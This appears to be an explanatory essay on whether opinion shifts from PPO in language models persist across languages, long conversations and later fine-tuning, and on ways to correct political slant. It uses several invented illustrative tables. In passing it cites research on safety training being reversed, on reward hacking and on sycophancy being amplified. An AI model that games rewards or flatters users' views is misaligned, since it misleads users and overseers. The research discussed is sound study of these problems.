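Suppose a before-and-after test shows that PPO raised a model's support for immigration from 40% to 60% of its answers. The shift might shrink when users ask in German, at the end of a long conversation, or after a developer fine-tunes the model again. It might also persist under all these conditions even though the model's internal representation of immigration has barely changed and only its output has. Each possibility needs its own test, because a shift that appears in every language could still vanish after a few hundred steps of further training.

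### New wordings, languages and long conversations

The best evidence on whether opinion shifts transfer between languages comes from an experiment with DPO. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. Only six models gave answers stable enough across wordings to analyze further. Those six expressed similar opinions in every language, although surveys show that public opinion differs between the countries.

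The researchers then trained two of the six models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos. The chosen answer was always left-wing in one version of the data and always right-wing in the other. Training in English moved opinions by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages was on the welfare state, in the Llama model trained toward the right.

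The experiment provides less evidence about whether the shift holds for new wordings, because the training examples and test questions used the same templates. A second test, which asked the models for opinionated summaries on four issues, provides better evidence. The left-trained models wrote the most left-leaning summaries and the right-trained models the least, so the shift carried over to free text. But almost all the models still leaned left in this test.

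Weeber and colleagues trained on political answers directly, which ordinary PPO does not do. They expect languages with less training text to follow English too, but they did not test any. Lerner and Yvon point out that machine translation can change the stance of a text, so extending the test to more languages would need people to check the questions.

A long conversation can change a model's answers without any training. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Grok-4's answers to political questions changed by 27.2% after in-depth reading, but only slightly after it did research. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted little in either setting. A test of a PPO shift therefore has to put the SFT model through the same conversation. These invented figures show why:

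| Condition | Support, SFT model | Support, PPO model | Shift (points) | Share of original shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English questions | 40% | 60% | 20 | 100% |
| New English wordings | 42% | 59% | 17 | 85% |
| German | 35% | 50% | 15 | 75% |
| After a long conversation | 45% | 50% | 5 | 25% |

The PPO model supports immigration in 50% of its answers both in German and after the long conversation. Because the SFT model's answers also changed, however, three-quarters of the shift remains in German but only a quarter remains after the conversation. Both models should see the same transcript, including the assistant's earlier turns, or they will be reacting to different conversations.

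### Why further training can undo a shift

Many models go through more training after the preference stage, in the same pipeline or when other developers adapt them. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that such training tends to pull models back toward the behavior learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in few bits. Suppose a model compresses a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a tiny third dataset. As the third dataset grows, compression of the other two gets worse. It deteriorates faster on the alignment data, by a factor roughly proportional to

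k = size of the pretraining dataset / size of the alignment dataset

If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the model's compression of the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. But the theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Order matters in practice, since even fine-tuning on the small Alpaca dataset quickly changed stances.

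In one experiment, the researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained them on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. They conclude that moving back toward the pretrained model is easier than moving away from it. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier checkpoints may simply have written more predictable text.

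Their other main experiment is more relevant to whether a shift lasts. They fine-tuned models to write positive movie reviews or safe answers, then trained them to do the opposite. Models that had received more of the original training started out better but got worse faster, and the decline later leveled off. The early decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues also saw this pattern with DPO, but they used DPO only to reverse behavior that supervised fine-tuning had produced. Their experiments therefore do not show how long a change made by DPO or PPO would last, and are too narrow to support their suggestion that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect elasticity. They also did not measure opinions.

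Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound differently. In their theory, it depends on the model's current answers and on how training on one text affects others. The simplest case treats each answer as a single token and ignores effects between different answers. If s is the share of answers on side A and the rest are on side B, supervised fine-tuning changes s at a rate proportional to

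s × (1 − s) × [ D − s × C_A + (1 − s) × C_B ]

D is the driving force. It is positive if the new training data resemble the model's A answers more than its B answers. C_A is the chance that two randomly drawn A answers are identical, so it measures how repetitive they are, and C_B is the same measure for B answers.

Suppose 60% of answers are on side A and the new data favor neither side, so D is zero. If C_A and C_B are both 0.1, the expression in brackets is −0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02, and A's share slowly falls. If C_A is 0.5 because the A answers have become repetitive, the expression is −0.30 + 0.04 = −0.26, and the pull away from A is 13 times as strong. PPO often makes responses less varied, so a shift it causes might fade faster than an equally large shift from varied fine-tuning examples, though this is still untested.

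In this simple case, the pull stops where s × C_A equals (1 − s) × C_B, which is at 50% if both sides are equally varied. It doesn't lead back to the pretrained model. Real models share parameters between answers, so they may end up elsewhere. An experiment on opinions could still distinguish a return to the pretrained model's stances from a drift toward an even split.

Huang and colleagues tested their theory on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The rebound worked in both directions, and models trained to misbehave also recovered quickly after training on benign data. Safety faded faster when the original safety examples had been less varied, even when the later training used Alpaca, a dataset that has little to do with safety. These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers did not measure the two forces directly.

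Whether the shift lasts also depends on which examples the model is later trained on. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), examples that differ sharply from the aligned model's predictions are especially likely to trigger reversion. Two neutral-looking datasets of the same size could therefore have quite different effects.

A model can also keep some effects of the original training after its score falls back to the baseline. When Huang and colleagues repeated the original training on such models, those that had first been trained for longer relearned faster. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports residual effects after rounds of reversing and restoring safety training, though some models resisted more than others. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) conclude that tests of a model's outputs cannot certify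 how it will behave after a later update.

### Opinions after later training

Later training can move a model's opinions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites work by David Rozado in which light supervised fine-tuning moved models to arbitrary positions on the political spectrum. So a developer could probably override a shift from PPO.

Training unrelated to politics can also change a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one model trained to prefer coastal sports teams and another trained to prefer southern ones. The models were expected to adopt the politics of those regions, but they behaved similarly. Both differed from the original model on many political questions, with no clear liberal or conservative tilt. The training data contained only opinionated questions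 with unambiguous answers, so the models may mostly have learned to express opinions.

The effect of repeated fine-tuning can depend on the political lean of the original text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned models on generated text, beginning with tweets by US senators. An extreme lean in the original tweets weakened, whether it was to the left or right. A moderate left lean grew stronger, while a moderate right lean reversed.

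Other results suggest that earlier training can limit what later training does. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), DPO changed the covert biases of Llama 3 8B less if the model had already had supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues found that stances from supervised fine-tuning mostly persisted through preference training, although PPO after fine-tuning on Alpaca was a large exception. Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning stage changed the model's value rankings less than any earlier stage, so the changes from DPO probably survived it.

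No study appears to have followed an opinion shift caused by PPO through later training. Bhatia and colleagues come closest. Their experiments show whether PPO preserves a model's earlier stances, but they ended with preference training, so they don't show whether the stances PPO produces would last through later training.

### An experiment to measure how much remains

The missing experiment would give the same further training to three checkpoints:

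- the SFT model from which PPO started
- the PPO model
- an imitation model, made by fine-tuning the SFT model on the PPO model's responses until its stance distribution matches the PPO model's

The SFT model shows how the further training changes opinions in a model that never had PPO. The imitation model shows whether a shift from PPO lasts longer than a similar one from supervised fine-tuning. All three models should be trained on the same examples in the same order, with the same learning rate and a fresh optimizer.

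The further training should not itself shift the model's opinions on the tested topics. Alpaca is unsuitable because about two-thirds of its examples are supportive, and WildChat is unsuitable because its many neutral examples would teach the model to be neutral. Mathematics, programming and translation are better choices, once a classifier has removed any examples that touch on contested topics. Elcock and colleagues found that even this kind of training can change a model's behavior in other areas, so the SFT model has to go through it too.

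At each measurement, the share of the PPO shift that remains is

(PPO branch now − SFT branch now) / (PPO model at step 0 − SFT model at step 0)

A branch here means one of the starting checkpoints as it goes through the further training. The same formula works for the imitation branch. Ji and colleagues saw the fastest decline at the start, so most of the measurements should come early. With invented figures for support for immigration, the results might be:

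| Step | SFT branch | PPO branch | Imitation branch | PPO shift remaining | Imitation shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 80% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 50% | 65% |
| 300 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 35% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 30% | 40% |

After 1,000 steps of further training, the gap between the PPO and SFT branches is 0.06, which is 30% of the original 0.20. Comparing the PPO branch with the SFT model's starting value of 0.40 would have put the remaining gap at 55%, because the further training raised support in the SFT branch.

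Measurement error can make these percentages unreliable. If the margin of error on the final gap is 0.04, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10. Even if the starting gap is exact, the share of the shift that remains could then be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the difference between the PPO and imitation branches could easily be noise. With a starting shift of 0.05, the same margin would add or subtract 80 percentage points from the share that remains. The experiment therefore needs a PPO run with a large shift, such as the one that raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. It also needs several random seeds, both for PPO and for the further training.

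Further training may also make the model take sides less often. Suppose the SFT model initially supports immigration 40% of the time and opposes it 40% of the time, while the PPO model supports it 60% of the time and opposes it 20%. If further training halves all four figures, the gap in support between the models falls from 20 to 10 percentage points, so half of the shift seems to have gone. But the PPO model still supports immigration three times as often as it opposes it, and the SFT model is still evenly split, so the shift in the log-odds of support against opposition is unchanged. The results should include both measures.

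Knowing the base model's stances would help interpret the direction of any change, although they are hard to measure. If the base model supports immigration 30% of the time, elasticity predicts that both branches will move down toward 30%. The gap between them could then close without either branch returning to the SFT model's 40%.

If the gap does close, the researchers can run a final test for lasting effects that the level of support doesn't show. They can repeat the original PPO run on both branches, starting from checkpoints with equal support, and count the steps each needs to reach 55%. If the branch that has been through PPO before needs fewer steps, the earlier shift still affects it.

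### Bypassing a behavior without removing it

Researchers first studied what preference training changes inside a model by looking at behaviors that are easier to define than opinions. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to recognize toxic comments. They then used the probe to find 128 vectors in the model's weights that make toxic words more likely when active.

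DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Many tiny weight changes across the network together kept those vectors less active. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they were able to bring the behavior back.

Later work by Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, supports part of this account. They studied four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, using activation patching, which means giving selected neurons in the original model their activations from after DPO and measuring how the output changes. Patching the toxic neurons reproduced at most 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama. DPO had spread small changes over all the neurons of the same type. Slightly more than half of these neurons contributed less to toxicity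 than before, and the rest contributed more.

If opinions work similarly, a search for a few "immigration neurons" would miss most of a shift. Even if the weights barely change, the shift may not be small or superficial, since tiny changes more than halved GPT-2's toxicity.

### Partisan structure in Llama 3.1

Tam looked for the same pattern in politics by comparing the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Instruct version writes balanced overviews where the base version often writes advocacy. *The Neutral Mask* investigates whether the model's internal representation of party politics also changed.

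Tam trained a linear probe on the Instruct version's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of 32, given one tweet from each party, the probe would score the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. The probe defines a direction w, and for any text with activations h at that layer,

partisan score = h · w

Positive scores are on the Republican side. Tam then calculated scores for 84 sentence openings in both versions. Most were about politics, but some were about history, science or everyday subjects such as cooking a steak.

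| Partisan score | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The base version scored highest on an opening about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and lowest on one about the American Civil Liberties Union. The Instruct version's scores were much closer together.

The Instruct version's average is slightly on the Republican side, but Tam found no right-wing lean in its text. About 68% of the average is a constant that comes from the congressional tweets used in the analysis. Much of the rest comes from a feature for formal, list-like writing, which was more common in Republicans' tweets.

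Tam identified this feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, here 64 at a time out of 32,768. Five other features matched recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base version and on none in the Instruct version.

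Tam also added individual features to the models' activations while they were writing. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base version called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct version still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure intact but cut its connection to the output.

The probe is good evidence for the first half of this conclusion, because it could still use the Instruct version's activations to tell the parties apart. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes. Lerner and Yvon's perplexity results are consistent with this, since instruction tuning barely changed which parties' speeches the models predicted better than others.

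The evidence that the connection has been cut is weaker. Tam notes that adding a feature moved the partisan score equally in both versions, and infers that the Instruct version's representations still respond. But adding a fixed vector to h changes h · w by the same amount in any model, so this result doesn't support the inference. Tam's earlier work found that pushing the Instruct version's activations along the whole probe direction could reverse its stances. At the same strength, this push moves the score about eight times as far as the anti-Biden feature does. The connection may therefore be weaker in the Instruct version but not cut.

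Tam studied only one model and trained the probe only on its Instruct version. The probe's direction may mean something different in the base version, and Tam warns against treating the base scores as a measure of partisanship. The fall in the standard deviation from 0.235 to 0.07 therefore shows that the activations became more alike along this direction, but not that the model became less partisan. A second probe, trained on the base version, would help to determine whether it did.

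The comparison also covers all of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training. None of that training used PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the SFT models with DPO at a β of 0.1. Meta also tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Tam's findings are therefore indirect evidence about PPO. The two algorithms share the same theoretical optimum, but actual runs can shift opinions by very different amounts.

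### Testing for an internal change after PPO

A direct test would compare the SFT and PPO checkpoints on texts that argue for or against immigration. Researchers would train a separate probe on each checkpoint to recognize which side a text takes, then try each probe on the other checkpoint. If both probes work well on both checkpoints, the representation of the topic has probably changed little. If each probe works only on its own checkpoint, both checkpoints still represent which side a text takes, but in different forms. The test texts should address different questions from the training texts, so that the probes can't succeed by recognizing particular phrases.

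Activation patching can then show where in the network the shift arises. While the SFT model answers a question, the researchers replace its activations at one layer with those the PPO model computes for the same text. If this raises support for immigration from 40% to 55%, it reproduces 75% of the 20-point shift. Patching the last layer will reproduce nearly all of the shift wherever it arises, so the useful result is the earliest layer at which patching starts to work. An early layer would suggest that PPO changed how the model processes the question, while a late layer would suggest that it mainly changed the choice of words.

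The percentages from separate patches do not have to add up to 100%. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that had become less toxic, toxicity in GPT-2 and Mistral fell further than it had with DPO, because the patch left out the neurons that had become more toxic. Patching an equal number of randomly chosen neurons gives a baseline for judging whether a particular group matters.

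## Limiting or correcting the shift

A developer who wants to limit a shift in opinions first has to decide which opinions the model should express. A base model's stances reflect its training text and vary with the prompt, so undoing everything after pretraining would replace one set of opinions with another that is harder to predict, rather than make the model neutral.

### Four possible targets

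The easiest target to measure is the stance distribution of the SFT model, from which PPO starts. A developer can preserve it without judging which views are right, and the KL penalty already pulls the model toward it. But this distribution often reflects arbitrary features of the fine-tuning data, as it did in the models trained on WildChat and Alpaca. It is therefore a weak standard for a finished product, though it remains a good baseline for detecting what PPO changed.

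Another target is neutrality, which OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted a version of. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). The strongest reason for neutrality is scale. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) points out that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

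Correcting the shift is difficult because people disagree about what is neutral. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. It asks Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, but someone has to decide which questions lack consensus. Giving a fringe claim as much space as a well-supported one also slants the answer. Evasion isn't a solution either, because Anthropic treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

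Customers can also influence how a company defines neutrality. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump had issued an order that barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" and named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat. A company that sells to the government has a commercial reason to adopt the government's idea of neutrality.

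A model could instead represent the range of public opinion. If 60% of people support a policy, the model could argue for it in 60% of its responses, but each user would get only one side, chosen at random. Describing the disagreement in every response would be more useful, although a stance test would classify those responses as neutral. Either approach keeps minority views visible. But the developer still has to choose which public to represent, and majorities can be wrong about facts. Xiao and colleagues' matching regularizer doesn't solve this, because it matches the reward model's preferences, not the public's.

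*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* suggests aiming for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before recommending policy. It cites a method that simulates such an assembly with language models. Simulation would be cheap, but the simulated citizens could bring back the leanings the developer is trying to remove.

Developers can also follow a published specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public document helps people tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature. OpenAI treats training that teaches behavior contrary to its Model Spec as a serious bug, so an unintended shift from PPO would count as one even if users liked the result. Under the Spec, only explicit instructions can override objectivity. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude turn off balanced perspectives, for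 example to produce one-sided material for debate practice.

A published rule can still be unfair, and company employees write and approve these documents. OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A word like "objective" can also be interpreted in many ways. For a general-purpose chatbot, the most defensible choice is probably a published rule that requires accuracy on factual questions and balance on disputes about values, with stance tests to check whether the model follows it.

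### Choosing the fine-tuning data

The earliest place to intervene after pretraining is the SFT data, which produced most of the large shifts in the experiments described earlier. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on responses written from four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then gave the model paired requests from opposing political sides, and a grader judged whether it helped both sides equally well. The even-handedness score fell from 82.0% before this training to 49.8% after it.

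Those examples slanted in both directions, which suggests that mixing left-wing and right-wing responses is a poor substitute for individually balanced responses. Harris and colleagues also trained a version in which each prompt stated the slant of its response. When they asked that model for an unbiased answer, it scored 64.8%, recovering just under half of the loss. Randomly assigned labels didn't help. A Claude model wrote the training responses and another graded the results, so the exact scores are less reliable than the direction of the change.

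Balanced examples cost money to write, and generating them with a model can introduce that model's leanings. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda) used model-generated examples to create a slant on purpose. Llama 3 70B selected social media posts that fitted an ideology, then wrote cleaner responses expressing similar views, because the raw posts were often badly argued. A developer could use a similar filter to remove slanted examples, but it would miss any slant that the larger model labeled neutral.

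### Balancing the preference pairs

Developers can also limit the shift by balancing the preference data. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each contain one response supporting immigration and one opposing it, and raters chose the supporting response in 600. If nothing else distinguishes the two sides, the Bradley–Terry model gives support an advantage of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Removing 200 of the pairs in which raters chose support leaves 400 pairs favoring each side and reduces the advantage to zero, but it discards a fifth of the data.

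Balancing the comparisons so that each side wins half the time can backfire if the responses supporting immigration had won because they were better written. The reward model can learn from the rest of the dataset to reward good writing. To fit a 50% win rate for the better-written side, it would then have to offset that reward by penalizing support for immigration by about 0.41. Two safer methods are to add pairs of equally good responses in which each side wins half the time, or to compare only responses that take the same side. The first requires new writing and labels, while the second gives the reward model no direct evidence about how to score the two sides against each other.

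Bhatia and colleagues found that reversing the stance labels reversed the direction of large DPO shifts, but this doesn't show that balanced labels produce stable opinions under PPO. The reward model can also inherit leanings from the language model it started as, so the developer should repeat the reward audit after balancing the data.

### Correcting the reward

A developer can also leave the data alone and correct the reward model's scores. The neutral reward introduced earlier, as a control for PPO experiments, removes each stance's advantage and keeps the ranking of responses within the stance. Adding one term extends it to any target distribution:

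corrected reward = neutral reward + β × ln( target share of the stance / SFT model's share )

At the optimum, the policy multiplies each stance's original share by exp(correction / β), which gives the target share. Suppose the SFT model is supportive in 20% of its responses to a question, neutral in 70% and opposed in 10%, and the target is 10%, 80% and 10%. With β at 0.05, the corrections are −0.035 for support, +0.007 for neutral and zero for opposition. PPO may still take a long time to reach the target if the SFT model rarely produces one of the stances.

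No published experiment appears to have applied this correction to a learned reward in PPO and then measured the model's opinions. The formula also removes justified preferences along with unjustified ones. If responses denying that humans are warming the climate score lower because they are false, equalizing the scores of the two stances would remove that penalty. The correction is therefore suitable for disputes about values but not for settled facts.

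Harris and colleagues tested a different approach with PPO. They left the reward flawed but described the flaw in the prompt. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The model received 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which the model had never seen in training.

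Models trained with the descriptions accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. Results varied a lot between runs, and three of the nine models trained with descriptions remained sycophantic. The method might also work if the prompt described an evaluator's political leaning, but Harris and colleagues' political experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not PPO.

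### Mixing pretraining text into PPO

PPO-ptx, the 2022 InstructGPT variant that adds pretraining text, maximized

PPO objective + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

where γ sets the weight of the added text. For recovering lost benchmark performance, its original purpose, Ouyang and colleagues found that it worked better than raising the KL coefficient.

Adding a pretraining loss term to PPO is a poor way to correct opinions. Pretraining text contains columns, speeches and forum arguments, and making them more probable doesn't determine what the model says when a user asks about abortion. If the text leans one way, the added term may reinforce that lean. It also requires extra computation at every update, and its effect on stances has not been measured.

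### Training for even-handed answers

Developers can also reward balance directly. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit written character traits, including one about avoiding strong partisan stances where reasonable people disagree. It reinforces this training with system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. These scores are for the finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of the character training.

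*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* compares models before and after a method the researchers call political consistency training. The researchers measure bias by asking a model the same question about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. Sentiment consistency measures whether both answers have similar framing, and helpfulness consistency measures whether the model answers with substance. A model that hedges on everything does well on sentiment consistency but badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that readily argues whatever the user requests does the reverse.

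The training uses about 1,000 prompts, divided equally between two kinds. One kind asks how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and the reward favors a substantive answer. The other asks the model to describe a topic. A judge model compares the answer with two reference texts, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant, and gives the most points for balance to an answer midway between them. The reward multiplies these points by points for helpfulness:

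| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The multiplication discourages the model from avoiding the question to stay balanced. A substantive answer with a slight slant receives a higher reward than a balanced but evasive one.

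The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, with GRPO. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 graded these results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training. With three other graders, sentiment consistency after training ranged from 45.2% to 59.8%, well above the original model's scores. On Anthropic's paired requests, which use different templates, even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%.

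The training also affected the model's choices between policies, although the reward didn't target them. On an axis derived from simulated preferences of American politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. This put it closer to the center but still on the Democratic side.

A system prompt alone was much less effective. Adding Anthropic's even-handedness instructions to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed. Prompting still takes little effort and is easy to reverse, and the tradeoff may be acceptable for some products.

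The training's main weakness is its definition of balance, which depends on reference texts written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the right-wing text is milder than the left-wing one, the midpoint will lean left. The researchers audited four possible sources and found that 97.6% of Gemini's pairs were distinct enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. But two distinct texts aren't necessarily equally far from a fair answer, and the researchers did not test references written by people.

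The evaluation's pairing of subjects is also debatable. The pairs include Islam and Christianity, empathy and logic, and individual politicians. An accurate account may treat paired subjects differently because the facts about them differ. The subjects and the definitions of bias come mainly from American and Western politics, and the tests cover only single responses.

The method could use the same reward with PPO, but the results above come from GRPO. They also measure framing and helpfulness, not the share of responses that take each side. A developer using the method to correct a PPO shift would still need to measure that share, and measure it again after any later training.

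### Side effects

Training for one desirable trait can change others. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train eight open models on each of 15 values separately, including fairness, honesty, empathy and open-mindedness. For each value, the study selected preference pairs in which only one response expressed it and marked that response as chosen, reversing the original label where necessary.

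Related values often rose together, so training for justice, for example, also produced more expressions of fairness. Models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more harmful requests, while those trained for creativity refused fewer, fewer even than models trained for violence or deception. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

Models trained on any of the 15 values used more empathetic and validating language, which is the most worrying result for a developer seeking balance. Training on open-mindedness, a natural choice for political even-handedness, had this effect too. Arora and colleagues conclude that the training made models more sycophantic, but their evidence is indirect because they tested for human-like and validating language, not whether the models adopted a user's political position.

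The reported side effects also reflect both training and a system prompt that told the model to express the value. In models that had already been through post-training, the prompt accounted for most of the increase in how often they expressed the intended value. Mistral's instruction-tuned model expressed it in 2.8% of responses originally, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. Comparing the original model with the trained and prompted one therefore can't show how much of the validating language came from DPO.

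Other consistency methods may have a similar drawback. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven ways of training models to give similar outputs for related inputs, using 108 models with deliberately introduced faults. The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) but amplified sycophancy. These results don't establish that political consistency training also amplifies sycophancy, but they are a good reason to repeat the tests of that training with users who state opposing political views.

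### Raising β or correcting one topic

Suppose an audit finds that responses supporting immigration score 0.1 higher than opposing ones, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.16. The SFT model supports immigration in 30% of its responses and opposes it in the rest, and the developer wants to preserve those shares.

Raising β also weakens improvements unrelated to immigration. To include this effect, suppose that 20% of the SFT model's responses on every topic are especially clear, whichever side they take, and that clarity adds 0.5 to the score. The table gives the shares at the optimum. The corrected versions subtract 0.1 from the score of every supporting response about immigration.

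| Setting | Support if the gap is 0.1 | Support if the gap is 0.04 to 0.16 | Clear responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05, no correction | 76% | 49% to 91% | Over 99.9% |
| β = 0.44, no correction | 35% | 32% to 38% | 44% |
| β = 0.05, corrected | 30% | 11% to 59% | Over 99.9% |
| β = 0.10, corrected | 30% | 19% to 44% | 97% |

Raising β to 0.44 keeps support near its starting share even if the audit is somewhat wrong. It also reduces shifts on topics the developer never audited. However, it removes most of the improvement in clarity, on mathematics and cooking as much as on immigration. Using the higher β only for immigration prompts would limit that loss to immigration, but would no longer reduce shifts on other topics.

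Correcting the reward preserves the improvement in clarity, but it depends heavily on an accurate audit. At a β of 0.05, an error of 0.06 in the estimated gap can leave support anywhere from 11% to 59%. The correction also does not address unaudited topics, and PPO can exploit mistakes in the classifier that identifies each response's stance.

Suppose the classifier mislabels one in ten supporting responses as opposing, so that they keep their extra 0.1. At the optimum for β = 0.05, true support rises to 41%, and nearly half of the supporting responses are mislabeled. Measured with the same classifier, support would appear to fall from 27% to 23%. The final test therefore needs human checks or a different classifier.

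In this example, the best compromise is to correct the reward and raise β to 0.10. This keeps nearly all of the improvement in clarity and halves the effect of an audit error on the log-odds. If a range of 19% to 44% is still too wide, auditing more matched responses would narrow it without weakening the rest of the training.
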